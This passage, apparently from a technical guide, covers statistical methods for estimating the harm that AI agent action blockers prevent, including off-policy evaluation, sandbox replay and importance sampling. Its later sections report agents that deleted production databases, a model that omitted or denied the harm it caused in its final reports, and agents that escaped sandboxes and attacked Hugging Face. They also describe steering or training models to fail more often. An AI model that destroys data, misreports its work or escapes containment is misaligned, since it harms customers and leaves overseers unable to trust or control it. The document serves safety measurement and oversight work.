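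For a blocker, one limitation of the method is that it assumes a constant harm rate. If a new model doubled the would-be harm in the second half from 1,000 to 2,000, the true total would be 3,000, but the weights above would give about 2,620 on average. Weighting both halves equally would still give the right total on average.

The other limitation is that the estimate becomes approximately normal only after many harms have been observed. The options in the simulations had evenly spread outcomes, and about 50 observations of the less common option were enough for approximate normality. In the running example, harms are so rare that 50 passed actions would usually include none.

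#### Keeping the probabilities away from zero

Adaptive weighting also fails if *e* falls too fast. Hadad and colleagues require it to shrink more slowly than 1/*t*, so that the holdout keeps gaining actions. The review *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* gives a simpler condition for trials that shift patients toward the better treatment. Standard tests work in large samples if each treatment's share of patients settles strictly between 0 and 1, which researchers can ensure by limiting the assignment probabilities. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2023) finds that limiting these probabilities also improves results in smaller samples.

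Kato, Yasui and McAlinn (2021), in *The Adaptive Doubly Robust Estimator for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, report the puzzling result that estimates were often more accurate when they used probabilities worked out from the data instead of the true ones. They think the true probabilities made the estimates unstable by coming close to zero early in the experiment. An operator can keep the probabilities away from zero by setting a minimum *e*, and should still use the logged values.

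A blocker's operator can avoid most of these complications by changing *e* rarely. If the operator changes it on a date chosen in advance, or because traffic has grown, the change doesn't depend on the harm seen so far, and the intervals designed for unequal weights still work. If the operator wants to be able to cut *e* after a bad week, they can use the betting-based confidence sequence from the sizing section, which remains valid without second weights. Its intervals are wider, but it doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

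## Judge a different threshold or blocker from the same log

A company may also want to know what would have happened last quarter if its blocker had used a higher threshold, or if a different classifier had made the decisions. *Off-policy evaluation* uses the log of one policy to estimate the results of another that never ran. The *logging policy* is the blocker, including its random draws, that produced the log, and the *target policy* is the one the company wants to judge.

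Each logged decision to allow or block an action gets the weight

(target policy's probability of that decision) / (logging policy's probability of that decision)

The company multiplies the harm that followed each decision by its weight and adds up the results. A flagged action that ran with an *e* of 1% has a weight of 1/0.01, or 100, if the new blocker would certainly allow it, and 0 if the new blocker would certainly stop it. A blocker built on a language model may give different verdicts on the same input. If it allows the action in 3 of 10 trial runs, the weight is about 0.3/0.01, or 30. The estimate of gross would-be harm in earlier sections is the special case in which the target policy allows everything.

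The company gets these weights by running the new blocker on the stored inputs, without rerunning any commands. The method requires *support*, meaning that every decision the target policy might make must have had a positive probability under the logging policy.

### How Stripe evaluated its fraud blocking

The payment company Stripe used this method for its fraud system, Radar, which gives every payment a risk score. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes a model that looked much worse when Stripe retrained it with the same features and algorithm after a year of blocking. The new data lacked the payments that the old model had blocked.

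Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. In the talk's made-up example, Stripe blocks payments that score above 50. Of 100,000 such payments, 5,000 go through and 4,000 of those turn out to be fraud, so the precision is 80%. Each of the 4,000 counts 20 times because only 1 in 20 payments was let through, which gives an estimated 80,000 frauds caught. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50, so the recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

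Stripe then replaced the uniform 5% with a probability that falls as the score rises. Many payments just above the threshold go through, but perhaps only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 of those with a score of 100. Manapat reasons that Stripe has a limited budget for deliberate fraud losses and should spend it where the model's predictions are least certain.

A second made-up example shows how to judge other thresholds from such a log. Four payments went through:

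| Score | Probability of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 1 | 1 | Fraud |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 0.2 | 5 | Fraud |

For each threshold, Stripe adds up the weights of the payments that score above it. Precision is the fraudulent share of that total. Recall is the weight of the fraudulent payments above the threshold divided by 6, the weight of all fraud.

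| Block scores above | Weight blocked | Fraudulent weight blocked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 6 | 60% | 100% |
| 50 (current) | 9 | 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 62 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 83% |

Thresholds of 62 and 40 both look better than the current one, but the case for 62 depends on one legitimate payment and the case for 40 depends on one fraudulent payment. Stripe had the same problem with real data. Its precision and recall over a rolling 90 days jumped whenever a single payment with a weight of 10,000 entered or left the window.

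Manapat says Stripe adapted the method from a paper on advertising models. Li and colleagues checked the same kind of estimate on a live search engine. They randomized which spelling corrections the engine used on about 15 million result pages, then estimated how a different version of the spelling system would perform. That version was running live in the same week, and the estimates closely matched its results. An estimate without weights was much further off. Their problem was easier than a blocker's, because clicks are common and each optional correction had a 10% to 90% chance of inclusion.

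### Stricter blockers are easier to judge than looser ones

The million flagged actions in the running example come from about 250 million reviewed calls, and the other 249 million all ran. Suppose a stricter blocker would flag another million of these, 150 of which did harm. Each ran with a probability of 1 and so has a weight of 1, which means the company can count the 150 directly. The count has no sampling error, but someone still has to notice the harm. That is probably harder here, because the company can take a snapshot before each of the 10,000 flagged actions it lets through but probably not before each of a million ordinary ones.

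The current blocker never stops the actions that only a stricter blocker would block, so the log doesn't show what agents would do after those blocks. The company can therefore estimate only the gross harm that the stricter blocker would prevent. To fill this gap, it could block a small random share of these actions, which would mostly just delay users.

A looser blocker is much harder to judge. Suppose it would allow the 300,000 flagged actions with the lowest scores, and 200 of these are harmful. About 3,000 of them ran in the holdout, where the company expects to see two harms. The estimate averages 200, but its standard error is 141. In 13% of quarters the company would see no harm, and could then exclude only totals above 300, by the rule of three.

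### Compare two blockers on the actions they treat differently

The current blocker stops 2,000 harmful actions and the looser one would stop 1,800. Separate estimates of these figures have standard errors of 445 and 422. If the two estimates were independent, their difference would have a standard error of 613, far too large to detect a gap of 200.

But the two estimates aren't independent, because both count the same harms among the 700,000 actions that both blockers would stop. Chance variation in those harms cancels out when we subtract one estimate from the other. The standard error of the difference therefore depends only on the 300,000 actions on which the blockers disagree, and it is 141.

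Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, give the general formula, in which each outcome gets the weight

(new policy's probability − current policy's probability) / logging policy's probability

This is zero wherever the two policies agree. In simulations of recommendation systems, the method detected real differences more often than checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlapped.

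The weights are essential when a new classifier is stricter on some actions and looser on others. Suppose it would stop the 150 harmful actions above but allow the 200 in the disputed group. The company would see 150 harms that the new classifier would have stopped and about two that it would have allowed, so the raw counts would make it look much better. But each of those two counts 100 times, so the new classifier would allow about 50 more harms overall. The standard error of that difference is 141, so the company can't tell which blocker is better.

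A company that already knows which change it is considering can raise *e* for the disputed actions. At 10%, the standard error falls to 42, but 20 of those harms get through instead of two. Stripe's falling probabilities suit this purpose, although they are a poor way to measure total harm, as explained in the last section. Li and colleagues also kept their randomization close to the existing system, because they reasoned that an improved version would probably not differ much from it.

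### Actions with little or no chance of running

If the logging policy never allows some actions that the target policy would, the estimate leaves out their harm. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2025) gives the size of this bias, which for a blocker is the harm those actions would do. Suppose 50 of the 200 harmful actions in the disputed group involve production databases, for which the company sets *e* to zero. The estimate then averages 150 instead of 200, however long the holdout runs.

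The company can find this problem before looking at any outcomes by counting the actions that the new blocker would allow but whose logged *e* is zero. The safest response is to change the new blocker so that it also stops those actions. Natsubori and colleagues instead borrow data from similar settings, such as other hospitals, where the missing choice was available. The company might borrow data from test environments, but it would have to assume that the harm there resembles the harm in live use.

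Small probabilities also make the weighted estimate less reliable. In a benchmark using simulated logs of decisions about whom to treat on a limited budget, Li varied how closely the logging policy resembled the rule being evaluated. In the least random logs, the weighted estimate was off by more than 10% in 8% of test settings when the logging policy used the same score as that rule, 13% when it used another plausible score, and 32% when it used an unrelated one. No weight in these tests exceeded 50, whereas every harm in a 1% holdout has a weight of 100.

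Effective sample size predicted fairly well which of Li's logs would give large errors, but it was a poor guide to which candidates had unreliable estimates within one log. Its correlation with the error had the expected sign in only 58% of logs. The number of harms seen among the disputed actions is probably more useful for choosing between blockers.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

A company can use a log to test any number of thresholds without running them, which Manapat presents as an advantage over live tests. When harms are rare, testing many thresholds also makes it easy to pick one that did well only by chance.

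Suppose the million flagged actions fall into ten kinds of 100,000, each with 200 harmful actions. The company plans to stop blocking whichever kind did the least harm in the holdout. Each kind has a 13% chance of showing no harm there, but the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is 76%. The estimate for the kind the company picks averages about 24 harmful actions, while the true number is 200.

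Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the estimate for the chosen policy is too favorable even if the estimate for each candidate is unbiased. The simplest remedy is to choose the policy using one quarter's harms and estimate its effect using the next quarter's. A company that can't wait can widen its intervals by dividing the 5% chance of error among the ten candidates. The upper limit for a kind with no observed harm then rises from 300 to 530.

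Cross-fitting the outcome model doesn't remove the bias if the company has already used the same harms to choose the blocker. In eight of Li's test settings, cross-fitting increased the bias by 16% to 36%. Learning the rule on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced the bias by 58% to 92%, but the resulting estimate describes how well the procedure for choosing a rule works, rather than how well one particular rule works.

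#### Choosing with a model's predictions

The problem is worse when the company relies on predictions alone. For example, if its sandbox check can't detect leaked passwords, the company would predict no harm from unblocking the commands that leak them.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) measured this effect by simulating the placement of refugees in cities. They built the simulation so that no placement rule could raise employment above the level from random placement, yet the usual model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60%. They also show that the bias can persist even when the model is accurate, past assignments were random and researchers choose and evaluate the rule on separate data. Of 55 *Management Science* papers that reported gains from such rules, 53 relied on model-based evaluation. Weighting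 by known probabilities remains valid on data that were not used to choose the rule.

Narrow confidence intervals make the model's predictions look more trustworthy than they are. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on real click logs from a Japanese fashion site, where the true click rate was 0.420%. The model's 95% interval, 0.438% to 0.474%, did not contain the true rate. The intervals from weighting did, but were about 20 times wider. Lee and colleagues, who work at the home-services marketplace Thumbtack, also found that none of their own candidate policies for choosing push notifications reliably beat the existing policy once they calculated the intervals correctly.

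### When traffic changes after the log

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) points out that weighted and doubly robust estimates describe the period when the log was collected. Using them as forecasts assumes that nothing has changed since. A blocker's traffic can change suddenly when a company upgrades its agent or adds a tool.

If only the mix of actions changes, the company can adjust for it. For example, if agents now propose twice as many deletions, the company can double the weights of the logged deletions, as long as a typical deletion is as dangerous as before. It can't do this for a new tool, because the log contains no actions that used it.

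Delayed reports make the log even older. Stripe allows 60 days for cardholders to dispute payments, so the results used to validate a new model are about two months old when the model goes live.

Using only the harm that shows up quickly would avoid the wait but could favor the wrong blocker. At Thumbtack, Lee and colleagues found that a same-day signal was associated with more sales across users, but it favored the messages that led to the fewest sales over 30 days. The rank correlation across messages was about −0.8, which is weak evidence because there were only five messages. A blocker that prevents many broken builds but few leaked passwords would look best in the first week.

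### When agents behave differently under the new blocker

The log records what agents did while the old blocker stopped nearly every flagged action. A looser blocker would allow many actions in the same session, and the agent might do things it rarely had the chance to do before. People who misuse agents may also adapt to the new rules, as described in the section on defining harm.

Drawing by session doesn't fully solve this. In the earlier example, an agent copies customer records and then uploads them. Under a session draw, either both steps run or neither does. A new blocker that allows the copy but stops the upload would produce sessions unlike any in the log, so those sessions have no support. You can still use the log to compare the current blocker with no blocker.

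Replacing the agent's model is a larger change. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that sessions logged with one model aren't a representative sample of what another would do, and proposes simulating the new sessions instead. Reweighting the logged sessions would require the probability of the logged text under each model. For long outputs, these probabilities become very small and their ratios unstable, according to *OTROPE* (2026). An operator who switches models should therefore start a new holdout.

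The log is most useful for eliminating bad candidates for a new blocker before a live test. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) found in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* that offline estimates reliably separated strong policies from weak ones but didn't necessarily rank the strong ones correctly. Their simulated live environment behaved exactly like the one that produced the log, so the estimates could be less reliable in real use.

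In the live test, the company would run the new blocker on a random 1% of sessions. If the new blocker is the looser one above, about two additional harms would get through, so the test would measure harm no more precisely than the holdout does. But it would show how agents respond to the new blocker, including what they do after it blocks them and how often they retry.

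## Estimate harms that are too severe to let through

A company may decide to block some flagged actions every time, such as those that could wipe a customer's production database. Suppose 20,000 of the million flagged actions in the running example are of this kind, and 100 of them would do harm. Because *e* is zero for these actions, the weighted estimate leaves them out and averages 1,900 harmful actions instead of 2,000. The missing 5% could still account for most of the losses.

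An outcome model can predict the harm from actions that are too severe to let through. But because none of these actions are let through, the doubly robust estimate has no observed outcomes to correct the predictions. Any harm estimate for this group therefore depends on assumptions.

### Report the two groups separately

*DOLCE* (2025) describes two responses to this problem. A company can switch to a quantity it can estimate from its log, such as the harm the other 980,000 actions would do, or it can calculate bounds on the unknown part. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) do both in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*. They use weighting for the cases that had a chance of being seen, then calculate the lowest and highest values that their assumptions allow for the rest.

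If the company assumes only that each action is either harmful or harmless, anywhere from 0 to 20,000 of the commands on the production databases could be harmful. Khan and colleagues narrow such a range by assuming a limit on how fast the average outcome can change as cases become less alike. Suppose every production command closely matches some command on a test database, and 0.2% of the test commands do harm. If the company assumes the two harm rates differ by at most 1 percentage point, no more than 1.2% of the production commands, or 240, would do harm.

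That assumption is hard to defend, because a command that is harmless on a test database can do severe damage on a production one. Khan and colleagues suggest varying the limit to see how much the answer depends on it. With a limit of 5 points, the maximum rises to 1,040. It is more plausible that a command is at least as likely to do harm on a production database as on a test one, which gives a minimum of 40.

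The company's report might look like this:

| Flagged actions | Would-be harmful actions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 980,000 that could pass | 1,900 (95% interval 1,140 to 2,970) | Random pass-through, with 19 harms seen |
| 20,000 that never pass | 40 to 240 | Assumed similarity to commands on test databases |
| The same 20,000 | 0 to 20,000 | No assumption about similarity |

The company shouldn't add the first two rows and call the result a 95% interval, because the range in the second row depends on an assumption that the holdout can't test.

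Comparing two blockers may not require any assumption, because actions that both treat the same way cancel out of the difference. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) shows that this holds even when the log contains no outcomes for the choice both blockers make. If both always stop production commands, the company can compare them without knowing what those commands would do.

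### Replay the action in a copy of its environment

A company can also replay these actions in a sandbox, as it did to supply predictions for the outcome model:

1. Restore the files, databases and running processes to their state just before the block.
2. Check that the copy behaves like the original.
3. Run the blocked action, let the agent carry on, and record the damage.
4. Restore the same state, leave the action blocked, and let the agent carry on from there.

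The difference between steps 3 and 4 estimates the net harm prevented. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which studies why agents fail, makes a similar comparison. It changes one of an agent's actions and compares the result with a "placebo" run, which repeats the original action from the same restored state. Before changing the action, it re-executes all the earlier actions and checks that every result matches the log byte for byte.

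An exact match is possible there because the environment is deterministic, but live systems seldom are. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) suggests publishing a measured rate of agreement between the restored environment and a reference. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that averaging more replays generally can't remove a systematic error. If backups always work in the restored environment but sometimes fail in the real one, the average of a thousand replays will still understate the damage.

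The company may not have saved enough evidence to replay every action. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes marking each replay as possible, degraded or impossible, with a list of the missing evidence. Suppose the company can faithfully replay 15,000 of the 20,000 production commands, and 70 of those 15,000 do harm. It should report 70 harmful actions found by replay and 5,000 actions with no result.

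The company can also replay the actions that passed in the holdout and compare the results with what happened. If replay detects only 15 of the 19 real harms, it probably misses some harm from production commands too. It may well miss a larger share there, because production systems are harder to copy.

#### What replays of real incidents reproduce

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tests how well offline copies can reproduce reported agent incidents. Its system, ROGUE-AI, built 108 replications of 96 incidents, nearly all with a matched control that removed only the suspected cause. In one incident, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database. The replication asks an agent to fix a bug in a project whose tests overwrite the production database, while the tests in the control use a temporary one. Current models wiped the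 production data in about half of the replication sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions.

Code measures the harm from the final state of the environment, because agents' own reports are unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

ROGUE-AI reproduced the reported harm in 89% of its 108 replications. Five current models reproduced 57 in the main runs, older or weaker models reproduced another 23, and 16 more worked after changes such as giving the agent more turns. Some model could therefore reproduce the reported harm in most of the rebuilt environments, but the 89% doesn't measure how accurately a replay predicts the damage from a particular command.

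The failures and repairs show what a replay can leave out:

- **Earlier context.** Seven of the 12 incidents that never reproduced were destructive actions or cloud operations whose reports said little about the session before the harmful command. A blocker's operator can avoid this problem by logging the whole session.
- **Product details.** In four data leaks, the product's interface automatically loaded an image from the agent's reply, which sent data to the attacker. A copy without that interface would show no leak.
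- **Damage outside the copy.** In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation coordinated on a message board, and some left their sandboxes and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. ROGUE-AI reproduced the coordination but not the escape, which depended on weaknesses in OpenAI's own infrastructure.

The replications use synthetic data and no real services, so they can't show what an outage would cost or how long customers would take to recover. For the most severe actions, these may be the largest losses.

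### Make a rare failure common, then weight it down

Replay requires a logged action, but some disastrous actions are so rare that no agent has proposed one yet. The company may still want to know how often its agent would propose one.

*Importance sampling* answers this by testing an altered model that fails much more often. Each failure gets the weight

(original model's probability of that output) / (altered model's probability of that output)

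The company uses the same weighting to judge a new blocker, but here the altered model is the logging policy. Because the altered model makes failures common, each failure gets a tiny weight, whereas the harmful actions in a holdout get large weights because they rarely run.

Suppose the original model fails once in a million runs and the altered model fails in 10% of runs. If every kind of failure becomes more common by the same factor, each failure has a weight of 1/100,000. A test of 1,000 runs with the altered model produces about 100 failures, and the estimated failure rate for the original model is 100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million. The relative standard error is √(0.9/100), or about 9.5%. With the original model, the company would need about 100 million runs to see 100 failures and get a similar error.

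The calculation is less favorable if some kinds of failure become more common than others. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a variance formula that leads to a relative standard error of

√((1 − *r* + *D*) / (*r* × *N*))

where *r* is the altered model's failure rate, *N* is the number of runs, and *D* measures how unevenly the alteration affects different failures. Suppose there are two equally likely ways to fail, but 99% of the altered model's failures are of one kind. *D* is then about 24 and the error rises to 50%. In 37% of tests, the rarer kind never appears. The company would then report about half the true rate, with a standard error that looks small.

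#### How the altered models work

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, add a vector to a language model's internal activations that makes harmful answers more likely. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get matching estimates, including for probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

Yang and colleagues instead train the model to fail. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, rewards the model for getting closer to the failure and penalizes it for departing from the original model's behavior. The penalty grows when the effective sample size falls too low. They tested 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most were the appearance of a particular word, because they could calculate the true probability independently. For the rarest of these on GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million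 parameters, the method, including training, took less than 1/800 of the computing time of ordinary sampling.

That comparison used a loose standard of accuracy. With 128 runs per estimate, 95% of estimates for the rarest events fell within a factor of about 15 of the truth, on average. Events that required three words in any order were harder to estimate. The gain for them was at most 11 times, and ordinary sampling was more efficient for the more common of these events.

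*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies failures that safety training has made rare. The researchers reverse the training's effect on the probability of each word, increasing the strength of the reversal until failures are common. They choose a suitable strength without labeling any outputs, then label 1,024 outputs at that strength. From the failures, they estimate the failure rate and how fast it is changing, then extend a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) back to the original model to estimate its failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, for rates down to a few in 100,000.

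They also applied importance sampling to the same outputs. It was often more accurate when the altered model failed in the same ways as the original, but very inaccurate when it didn't. In one coding task, none of the original model's failures appeared among the altered model's, and importance sampling gave an estimate of about 1% of the true rate, while the straight-line estimate was 31% too high.

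All three papers tested short outputs, but an agent's session may contain thousands of words. The weight for a whole session is the product of the ratios for every token, so small differences compound. A 1% difference at each of 2,000 tokens, always in the same direction, changes the weight by a factor of more than 400 million. These methods also need access to the model's token probabilities or weights, which a company that rents its model may not have.

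#### The danger of causing failures on purpose

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) object in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even in testing. In the example above, the company causes about 100 failures to measure a rate of one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need as many failures for the same precision, but producing them would take about 100 million tests, which few companies would ever run.

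A sealed test environment with synthetic data removes most of the danger if it stays sealed. The Hugging Face attack came from sandboxes that OpenAI meant to be isolated, so the objection is serious for agents with network access or hacking skills. The altered model is also dangerous in itself and needs protection from theft.

### Extrapolate from near misses

*Extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics also used to forecast floods, can estimate the worst cases without causing them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply it to harmful answers in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure the probability *p* that each test prompt produces the harmful behavior, even if no sampled answer does, and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They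 fit a line to the top ten scores and extend it to estimate the highest score among many more prompts.

One method used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

The forecast can fail badly if the test set lacks a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which such prompts make up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, in which case the line describes only the safer prompts. On real prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They propose training models to make their worst cases easier to forecast. This training cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in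 their two main experiments, but an operator could use it only if it can retrain its model.

### Attempts are not the same as harm

Importance sampling and extreme-value forecasts estimate how likely a model is to take a particular action in a given situation. To estimate the harm a blocker prevents, a company also needs to know how often the situation arises, whether the blocker flags the attempt and how much harm the action would cause.

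Suppose an agent attempts a certain disastrous action in one of every million sessions. In 10 million sessions, the company would expect 10 attempts. If the blocker flags 8 of them and replay suggests that half of those would do harm, the blocker prevents about 4 harms. If the attempt rate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the estimate could be anywhere from about 1 to 12, even if the other numbers were exact.

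The mix of situations can matter more than any of these errors. Angell and colleagues found one question for which the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer. The chance was 19% for the most dangerous of 25 rewordings. If 1 in 1,000 users chose that wording, they would receive nearly all the harmful answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues therefore make the share of malicious users an explicit input when they estimate how often people get around a model's safeguards (*SCARCE*, 2026).

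ROGUE-AI's results need the same adjustment. The five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of test sessions, but every test session contained the hazard. If 1 in 10,000 real sessions contains a similar hazard and a model makes the mistake in a quarter of them, the mistake occurs in 1 in 40,000 real sessions.
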